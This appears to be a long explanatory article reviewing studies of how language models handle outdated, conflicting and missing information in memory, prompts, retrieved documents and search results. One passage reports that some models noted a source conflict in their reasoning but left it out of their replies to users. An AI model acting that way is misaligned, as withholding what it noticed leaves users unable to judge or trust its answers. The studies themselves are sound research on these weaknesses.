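| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
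| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without added memory, but it did worse on knock-on changes than on changes to the same attribute, whichever question it was asked. Qwen3.5-27B did not always act on changes it could recognise. It recognised 76% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but took only 39% of them into account when planning.

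Models scored by far the lowest on the false-premise questions, but these questions are also the most debatable. The request for a maintenance plan comes after the broken leg, so it is the latest evidence about the user's cycling. A careful assistant would mention the injury, but one that writes the plan without mentioning it may be trusting the user rather than ignoring earlier information.

In many of these failures, the system retrieved the new information but didn't use it. On direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new message 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. On false-premise questions, the answer was wrong in 99.0% of the cases where LightMem retrieved the new message. When a new message contradicted an old entry, LightMem also often found that entry, but it flagged only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update. In two Qwen models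 without a memory system, attention to the newer conversation tended to be relatively higher when the planning answer was correct.

CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, resolves the conflict when the new message arrives. It extracts the possible change, then looks for old entries about the same attribute and about other areas the change might affect, such as commuting after an injury. A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. When someone asks a question, the answering model uses the entries that are still active, and the system blocks premises based on stale ones.

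CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the false-premise questions. Without them, Gemini would average about 72% and CUPMem 64%. On planning, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini on its own. The same team designed both CUPMem and the test, although they fixed CUPMem's list of attributes before the evaluation and drew it up separately from the list used to create the scenarios.

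*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) traces CUPMem's planning failures to the stage where the model writes its answer. Its remedy is to have the model draft an answer, list the premises the draft relies on, and use memory to label each one valid, stale or unknown. This check can miss premises that matter because a draft often leaves them unstated. For example, a commute plan can depend on the unstated premise that the user is able to cycle.

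### What one explicit sentence adds

A comparison of explicit and implied updates should change only the wording of the update. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) did this with two recent models. The benchmark simulates six months of chats with an assistant, in which life events change what users want. One user who likes Socratic discussion starts to prefer direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, but never says so. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user now.

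For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event and any later ones that expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user states the change. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Context | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, about 117,000 tokens | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only, about 5,300 tokens | 27.0 | 58.0 |
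| Relevant conversations and the explicit sentence | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing 95% of the text did not help, so finding the evidence was not the difficulty. The explicit sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. An unrelated sentence in the same place barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini's by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini's 11-point gain may be chance.

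Even when the change was stated explicitly, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply half the time. Some of these errors may be due to the reply options. When the two models read one reply at a time and had to name the preference it reflected, they agreed with the benchmark only about 82% of the time.

### Labels, dates, sources and order

When a prompt contains both an old and a new statement, a model can use several cues to choose between them. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four cues on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. In one scenario, the office assistant's problem, a calendar entry under the heading "current context" gives Room B and a stored note gives Room A. Without the note, the models answered almost perfectly. A plain outdated note misled the smallest model 19% of the time and never misled the others.

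The researchers then tested all 16 combinations of four changes to the note: removing the label that marked it as a note, dating it later than the calendar entry, giving it an official-sounding source, and putting it first instead of last. For each change, they compared how often the models followed the note in the eight combinations with that change and the eight without it. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

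| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Later date than the calendar entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| First instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The false date harmed the two larger models most. In a separate series that made the note increasingly plausible, the 8B model went from never following it to always following it. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models are better at reading dates and so rely on them more. In support of this, the larger models read the dates correctly in a separate check, and their errors jumped as soon as the note was one day newer than the calendar entry, then levelled off. Restoring the label removed the jump.

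Preferring the later of two dates is usually right, so the error here is more in the date than in the model's reasoning. A memory system could produce wrong dates by accident. If it rewrites its notes every Wednesday and stamps them with that day's date, Monday's invitation appears newer than Tuesday's correction.

When the prompt contained both an outdated and a current statement, with nothing to tell them apart, the four models were right 37–49% of the time. Adding each statement's source and date raised this to 79% and 72% for the two smaller models, and to 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated statement beforehand raised all four to between 95% and 100%. That is a best case, because the researchers knew which statement to remove, and a real system would have to work that out. Adding dates avoids that decision, but the models that gained most from true dates were also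 misled most by false ones. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

Models this small may not behave like frontier models. Even within this range, the effect of size depends on the cue, since the larger models were better at resisting a plain note but worse at resisting a misdated one. The pattern is less regular in the Llama family, where a false date added 6, 53 and 41 points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. A frontier model might recognize that a calendar is a more reliable source about rooms than a note, whatever their dates, but the study can't show whether it would.

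### When the old version is the only one

A model may also receive only the old version from a search or a colleague. Hu and Ramachandran tested this by leaving out the calendar, and the Qwen3 models followed the outdated note 92–100% of the time. We can't infer much about their judgement from this, because nothing in the prompt showed that the note was out of date. But an outdated note can be worse than none, since without it the models guessed among three options and were right about a third of the time.

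In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same in programming. They took 17 functions, from five Python projects, whose list of arguments had recently changed, and asked two models to write code that calls them. The prompt contained the current version of the function, the old one, both or neither, without indicating which was which. The table shows how many calls, out of 17, matched the old version.

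| Version in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 15 | 13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

When shown neither version of the code, each model got one of the 17 calls right, and the other 16 matched neither version. When shown the old version, the models instead wrote plausible calls that fit the outdated project, most often leaving out an argument that the function now needs. The order of the two versions did not affect the totals when both were present. In earlier trials, strong models could ignore old code if the task named the version to use. With only 17 examples, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the conditions is large.

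The models in these tests had no other way to find the right answer, but sub-agents often do. An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which may inherit the agent's notes, including conclusions that the agent has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested sub-agents that could always work out the answer from the records they were given. In one task, the sub-agents had to find the largest spending category. The records showed that it was dining, but an inherited note from before the last purchases listed groceries. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column comes from a separate run with slightly different baselines.

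| Qwen3 model | Records only | Records, correct note and 32 copies of the old note | Records and 32 copies of the old note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53 | 53 | 22 |
| 1.7B | 66 | 47 | 1 |
| 4B | 82 | 97 | 10 |
| 8B | 85 | 98 | 6 |

The 4B and 8B models could do the sums, but without the correct note they repeated the old conclusion about nine times out of ten. One correct note protected them against 32 wrong ones. Only the 1.7B model did worse with the mixed notes than with none. The smallest model also followed the old notes often, but the correct note helped it about as much as the old ones hurt it.

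Few agents would pass on the same note 32 times. In a more realistic version of the experiment, the main agent wrote its own notes, first from partial records and then from complete ones. The 1.7B model did worse with these notes than with none, even when the sub-agent received only one copy of the old note. Passing on only the correct conclusion worked best, with an average accuracy of 94.8%, compared with 73.7% with all the notes and 71.5% with none. Again, this relied on the researchers knowing which conclusion was correct.

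### Are the scenarios contrived?

One could object that researchers design these scenarios to trip models up, and some of them support this. In one of STALE's examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has left Portland. But the user might just be on holiday. Similarly, a broken leg only interrupts a cycling habit, so the old information is right again after a few months.

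Li and colleagues did the most to check their scenarios against real people. Three annotators read what the user had said about a life event, along with the old preference, and chose the preference the user would have afterwards. In 86.7% of 60 cases, the majority picked the answer the benchmark counts as correct, so the intended answers are not arbitrary. On the 42 questions where all three picked that answer, models given the full history scored 33.3% (GPT-6 Astra) and 76.2% (Gemini 4 Argon). The annotators had an easier task, since they knew which event and which preference mattered, and the question itself hinted at a change.

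The researchers also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, asking them to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events changed several related preferences by three points or more on a seven-point scale, so an assistant that dropped a user's old preferences after every event would usually be wrong. A benchmark that tested only changed preferences would reward an assistant for doing this, so HorizonBench includes questions about preferences that stayed the same, which make up 41% of the total. The study's participants were mostly young and worked in data annotation or AI training, and planned experiences may change people less than an injury or a new job.

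Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%. On average, the models got 25.1% of the questions about changed preferences right, and only slightly more, 27.9%, of those about unchanged ones, so most of their errors have little to do with outdated information. Scores were also low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. With a looser filter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. However, 54.3% of the wrong answers still matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

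The studies of code and of repeated updates are less open to this objection, because Weng and colleagues used real changes from public projects, and in Wang and Sun's test the last value is correct by definition.

### Does more reasoning remove the error?

So far there is little sign that reasoning before answering keeps models from using outdated information. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason first, and the reasoning version did better in only one case. The models could often say that the answer was at the very end of the stream and still give an old value. In the delegation study, the 1.7B model's loss was about the same with reasoning (17 points) as without it (15 points). Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models chose the outdated preference in 28.7% of their wrong answers, and its other models did so in 29.9%.

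*The Memory Trust Gap* also reports that reasoning does not help, but it tested this only where the outdated note was the sole source, so the model could not have found the right answer by reasoning. The other comparisons used small models or models from early 2025, or they compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. A current frontier model might still catch more outdated information if it reasoned for longer.

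Models can also give up old conclusions too readily. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested ten open-weight models by retracting one piece of evidence after they had reached a conclusion. On one synthetic task, the models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when the retraction changed the answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the remaining evidence still supported the original conclusion. Reasoning step by step improved the results but left many errors, and telling the models to reassess the evidence helped only slightly and inconsistently. An assistant with this weakness might drop Room B because the organiser withdrew a reminder, even though the organiser has not withdrawn Tuesday's message.

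## How do models choose between the prompt and what they learned in training?

When both versions of a fact are in the prompt, a model can compare them, but often the older version is only in its weights. A model trained in 2025 may have learned that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, but Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March 2026. The model should follow a news report about Lores in the prompt, but it should keep to what it learned over a claim in the prompt that London is the capital of Poland.

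A model can therefore err by relying on what it learned in training when the evidence in the prompt is right, or by following that evidence when it is wrong. A model that always follows the prompt will give the right answer in the PayPal example but the wrong one in the Poland example.

### Measuring both errors

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured both errors with 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They paired web pages that gave opposite answers, which made 920 cases, and asked each question without a page, with the correct page and with the incorrect one. They then calculated two rates:

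$$P_{\text{over-reliance}} = P(\text{wrong with the correct page} \mid \text{wrong without a page})$$

$$P_{\text{misled}} = P(\text{wrong with the incorrect page} \mid \text{right without a page})$$

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an over-reliance rate of 66.5% and was misled 58.7% of the time. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, had rates of 38.3% and 31.9%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by over-relying on what they learned in training than by being misled by an incorrect page. But their over-reliance rate covers only the cases a model got wrong without a page, which for Llama were 22.1% of the total. Over-reliance therefore accounts for about 15% of all Llama's cases, while the incorrect page turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 40%. Some of the apparent over-reliance may also be misreading, because the correct page lowered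 Llama's accuracy from 77.9% to 70.0%. The prompt also told the models to answer from the page, so a misled model was following instructions.

GPT-4o answered correctly in 77.5% of cases without a page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with an incorrect page. Its over-reliance rate was therefore at most 11% and its misled rate at least 17%, so the main risk for this stronger model was being misled by an incorrect page.

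### Why early studies disagreed

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), the first large study of such conflicts, found that models often ignored the text in the prompt. The researchers replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that in one example the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A T5 model trained on questions about news articles still gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Adding altered passages to the training data of a second model, trained on general questions, almost eliminated this behavior.

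Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues that the passage is false. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London becomes the capital of the USA but still has the Washington Monument. Models followed such passages far less often than coherent ones that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answer. GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time when given two coherent passages for the false answer, but 65.4% of the time when given one passage for each answer.

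*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the document was. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but not 300 mg. Across 1,294 questions, when the model's own first answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When their first answer was wrong and the document was correct, both followed the document about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus followed fewer false documents without becoming worse at using correct ones. Models were also more likely to follow the document when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

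### Three situations, three predictions

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argued that results like these seem to conflict because the experiments put models in different situations, or "regimes". Each has its own prediction:

- The prompt contains only a document. The model follows it if it is coherent, however well the model knows the fact.
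- The model's own answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just given it. The model then defends facts that it met often in training.
- The task says which source to use. The instruction decides.

The test paired each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with one false sentence, such as one that names the wrong director for a film. Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence, for the third of questions with the fewest page views and the third with the most. The last column comes from a separate run with 100 questions and leaves out replies that gave neither the correct answer nor the false one.

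| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: well known | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

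### Did the predictions hold?

When the false sentence was the only context, every model except Llama followed it almost always, whether the subject was obscure or well known. With the other four models' rates so close to 100%, any effect of prior knowledge would be hard to detect. The experiment also used only one kind of sentence, so it did not test whether coherence matters.

Other studies support the part about coherence. In *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), replacing a one-line false claim with a coherent passage made all 31 models more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 percentage points. The same study suggests that knowledge matters too. When the prompt contained only a false sentence, 17 of the 31 models were more likely to stick to the correct capital for often-mentioned countries than for rarely mentioned ones, though Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were not.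 ClashEval also found that a model's confidence made a difference when the prompt contained a single document.

The results fit the second prediction better. After giving their own answer, four models followed the false sentence 21 to 31 percentage points less often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. For Gemini, the difference was only 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence less often when its earlier answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation (84.0%) than when the user's message reported that answer (98.2%).

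*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are most likely to keep their learned answer despite the prompt when the fact is changeable, and that changeability predicts this better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but those questions were mostly about facts that stay the same. If changeable facts are the hardest to override, models are least likely to use new information for the facts that most need updating.

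The third prediction held best. All five models followed the sentence every time when told to use only the document, and much less often when told to use their own knowledge. This builds on *Task Matters* (2025), which sorted tasks by the source of knowledge they require. However, the second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the experiment mainly measured how well models follow an explicit hint. A developer has to know which source is better to write the right hint, and the better source differs between PayPal and Poland. Decoding methods that shift the balance between the two sources as the model writes have the same problem.

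Wording that doesn't mention sources can also change whether a model relies on the prompt or on its training. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the question about a capital into an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course", Qwen3-14B's reliance on what it had learned in training shifted by more than 80 points. Results from a single prompt template are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

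### Telling the user about the conflict

A model that can't tell which source is right can still point out that they disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models do this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They chose questions in psychology, economics and health that all five usually answered correctly, and added a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted more than the others. Only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. The models usually rejected the openly absurd claims in an older benchmark.

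In the most common failure, the model followed the document without mentioning any conflict. But Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their replies. A user who sees only the reply would not learn that the model had noticed a problem.

### Outdated answers after a web search

In most of these tests, the model was right and the researchers had put false information in the document. In everyday use, the model's knowledge is often out of date and needs correcting from search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, October 2026), a study from Imperial College London, tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any of the models' developers. The facts included football transfers, company results, deaths and changes to drug labels.

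The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same ten saved search results for each fact. The ten results always included a page with the current answer. Each result had a title, an address and a short snippet, and the models could open the pages.

Search helped every model. Accuracy at judging whether a claim was true rose by 27 to 42 percentage points, and the models reached 86–95% on direct questions. But they often answered from the snippets without opening a page. Luna did so in 53.6% of its own searches. With the saved results, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b.

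In one case, Luna had to check whether Chriss was still PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and said he was, linking to an outdated article on PayPal's site.

The table gives error rates in percent with the saved results, for all models together. A citation counts as unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Unfaithful citations |
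|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3 | 2.3 |

On sports questions, the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time when they opened no page and 2.1% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. These comparisons do not prove that opening a page prevents errors, because they pool different models, and qwen3-8b, which opened pages least often, was also the least accurate on direct questions.

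Walters and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment in which they asked three models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs. Each question included a claim that named the athlete's old club. They compared three conditions: no evidence, the search results, and the athlete's current Wikipedia page placed directly in the prompt. The table shows how often the models accepted the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

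| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma and gpt-oss made almost no errors when the page was in the prompt. Gemma failed 14 times with the search results, and in all 14 cases it had not opened a page. This suggests that the two larger models could use the page when they had it, and that much of their problem was that they didn't read it.

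But some of the errors seem to come from the search results rather than from parametric knowledge. Qwen accepted only one outdated claim when given no evidence, but 16 when given the search results. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the old club. A model that repeats such a snippet is using outdated information from its prompt, as Luna may have done with the PayPal article. Putting the Wikipedia page in the prompt also removed these snippets, which may explain part of the improvement.

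The position of the question may matter too. In a search, the question comes before all the pages the model opens. Walters and colleagues reran 157 attempts that had failed to find the outdated line in a short fact sheet, this time repeating the whole prompt after each page. This fixed 41 of them (26%), though some might have succeeded on a second run anyway.

### The new answer leads, then loses

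To see what happens inside a model when it has the page and still gives the old answer, the researchers used layer readouts. They wrote two prompts about each transferred player. Both listed the old club as a fact and asked for the current one, but only one included the player's current Wikipedia page. They then measured how much the page changed each club's score at the point where the answer begins:

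$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = s(\text{new club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{new club} \mid \text{no page})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = s(\text{old club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{old club} \mid \text{no page})$$

The table shows scores averaged over the upper third of the layers. Each model's scores are on a different scale, so they can be compared only within a model.

| Model | Answer given with the page | Cases | $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ |
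|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

Even when a model gave the old answer, the page had raised the new club's score, though less than in the successful cases. It had also lowered the old club's score much less than in those cases. In qwen's failures, the new club typically ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss. In gemma's nine failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

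These readouts are correlational because the researchers did not change any hidden states to see whether the answer would change. The late rise of the old club may therefore accompany the error without causing it. The experiment also can't show that the old club came from training, since both prompts stated it as a fact.

The results may not apply to the strongest models either. The only proprietary model in the study was Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, which the researchers chose because of its cost. They could not examine Luna's layers, so the readouts cover only open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

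### Smaller and larger models

Small models have more trouble using a passage at all. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first asked four models questions without any text, to find out which each could already answer. The models then received either passages from an ordinary search or a set whose first passage always contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one for three Qwen2.5 models.

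| Model size | Not known before: answer in passage | Known before: ordinary search | Known before: answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

A fourth model, with 360 million weights, answered no questions correctly when given passages, though it had answered only 11 correctly without them. The 7-billion-weight model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without passages. Passages containing the answer raised its overall accuracy by 4.2 points, because it gained 11.9 points on questions it had missed before and lost 7.7 on questions it had answered correctly. With ordinary search results, it scored 3 points lower than with no passages. Telling the 3-billion-weight model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

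Pandey concludes that small models struggle mainly with using the text, not finding it, but the low scores exaggerate the problem. The scoring marked correct answers wrong if they were full sentences, and counting them would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. A passage could also contain the answer by chance, such as the right year in an article about something else. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, where answering often requires several passages. In Xia's study, the larger Qwen2.5-14B did far better when given all the passages it needed, and its size probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

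Larger models also rely more on what they learned, according to Fouilhé and colleagues. This is compatible with larger models reading the prompt better, because a small model often has no knowledge that conflicts with the prompt. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, so they were not giving up a correct answer when they repeated a false author from the prompt. Reliance on learned answers also depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

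## Do models notice that information is missing?

In the cases so far, the right answer was in the prompt, in the weights or on a page the model could open. Sometimes it is in none of these, as when the organiser announces that a meeting has moved but doesn't give the new room. The office assistant's messages are about the right meeting and mention a room, so it has to recognise that they don't include the new one.

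### When is the information sufficient?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, so a context can be sufficient even if the model misreads it or the answer it supports is false. Monday's invitation on its own is sufficient context for the answer "Room A".

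Whether or not the context is sufficient, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, which gives six outcomes:

| Context | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The model used the evidence or already knew | It ignored or misread the evidence | It refused needlessly |
| Insufficient | It already knew or guessed well | It guessed badly | It recognised the gap |

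Joren and colleagues filled these cells by having people label the contexts of 115 difficult questions. The table gives the percentage of each kind of reply.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
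| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |

With insufficient context, all three models abstained at least half the time, but Gemini and Claude still answered wrongly in more than a third of cases. On three larger benchmarks, models given insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. A language model did the labelling for these benchmarks, and it had agreed with the human labels 93% of the time.

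The strongest models also answered 35–62% of the benchmark questions correctly without sufficient context. Often, what they had learned in training supplied the answer or filled a gap in the text. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence.

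### One search helps, more searching may not

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they received retrieved text. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained every time without retrieval and 18.6% of the time with it. However, the retrieved text contained enough information to answer 77.4% of the questions, so most of the drop in abstentions was justified.

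A fairer test looks only at questions that the retrieved text cannot answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 300 such questions about features added to the game Minecraft after March 2025, and 700 questions that a copy of the game's wiki from before that date can answer. The 27 models tested could search that copy. The table gives averages in percent over 40 configurations, since some models ran both with and without thinking.

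| Searches | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| One | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Up to two more, if the model asks for them | 46.4 | 69.3 |

One search made the models much more likely to say that they lacked the answer, perhaps because the search results indicated that the wiki did not mention the item. Further searching undid part of this gain and barely improved accuracy. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained on a question about the "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but after searching again it answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Models also abstained correctly less often when they retrieved ten passages at once instead of five. More related text seems to give a model more material to build an answer from, although the experiment can't separate the effect of extra text from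 the effect of extra searches.

In many of the failures, the model denied that something existed rather than inventing an answer. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3-32B replied that the game has no such item, so it would give none. The armor gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as an error, because one cannot establish from an old wiki that something doesn't exist today. Their prompt did not warn the models that the game might have changed. If premise denials count as abstentions, one search still helps and further searches still do harm.

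### Gaps that leave no trace

The name of an unfamiliar item is at least a sign that something may be missing, but a passage can also look complete when it isn't. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which a distributor must report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". Elsewhere, the contract defines Trademarks as only the names in an attached list. A model that sees just the reporting clause concludes that the distributor must also report the use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

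Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the clause alone could count as sufficient because it supports a plausible answer. Only someone who knows the rest of the contract can see that something is missing. When Wu and Xiao searched such contracts, only 29–44% of the sets of passages returned included the contract's definition.

They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions. The table shows error rates in percent.

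| Word in the question | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones, presumably because the models assumed the usual meaning. A short explanation drawn from the source cut GPT-6 Astra's overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%, so it could apply the special meanings once it was given them. Having the model explain the word from its own knowledge helped little. DeepSeek's accuracy was 69.9% with no explanation, 70.8% with its own and 96.6% with the source's definition.

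Asking the model again often fails to expose such an error. Of DeepSeek's 229 wrong answers, 93 were the same in all ten repetitions, and the model's stated confidence was little help in identifying the errors.

In the real contracts, adding the definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of this may be due to the questions, which a language model drafted. When two other models checked 20 of them, both supported the official answer for only 13. The questions also had no "can't tell" option, so the study shows how missing definitions mislead models, but not whether the models would have asked for them.

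### Spotting what someone has removed

A gap should be easier to find when the complete version is there for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which penalise both missed lines and false alarms.

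| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

The documents were short, and the models had little trouble when Fu and colleagues reversed the task by inserting lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. The three models they tested this way scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Removing fewer lines made the original task harder, possibly because each gap then interrupted an otherwise continuous text.

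Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, because a missing line has no key for a query to match. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that looks for the copy of a missing line still returns a mixture of other lines. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also turns the task into finding a visible string and copying the line that belongs there. The high scores on numbers show that attention does not make the task impossible.

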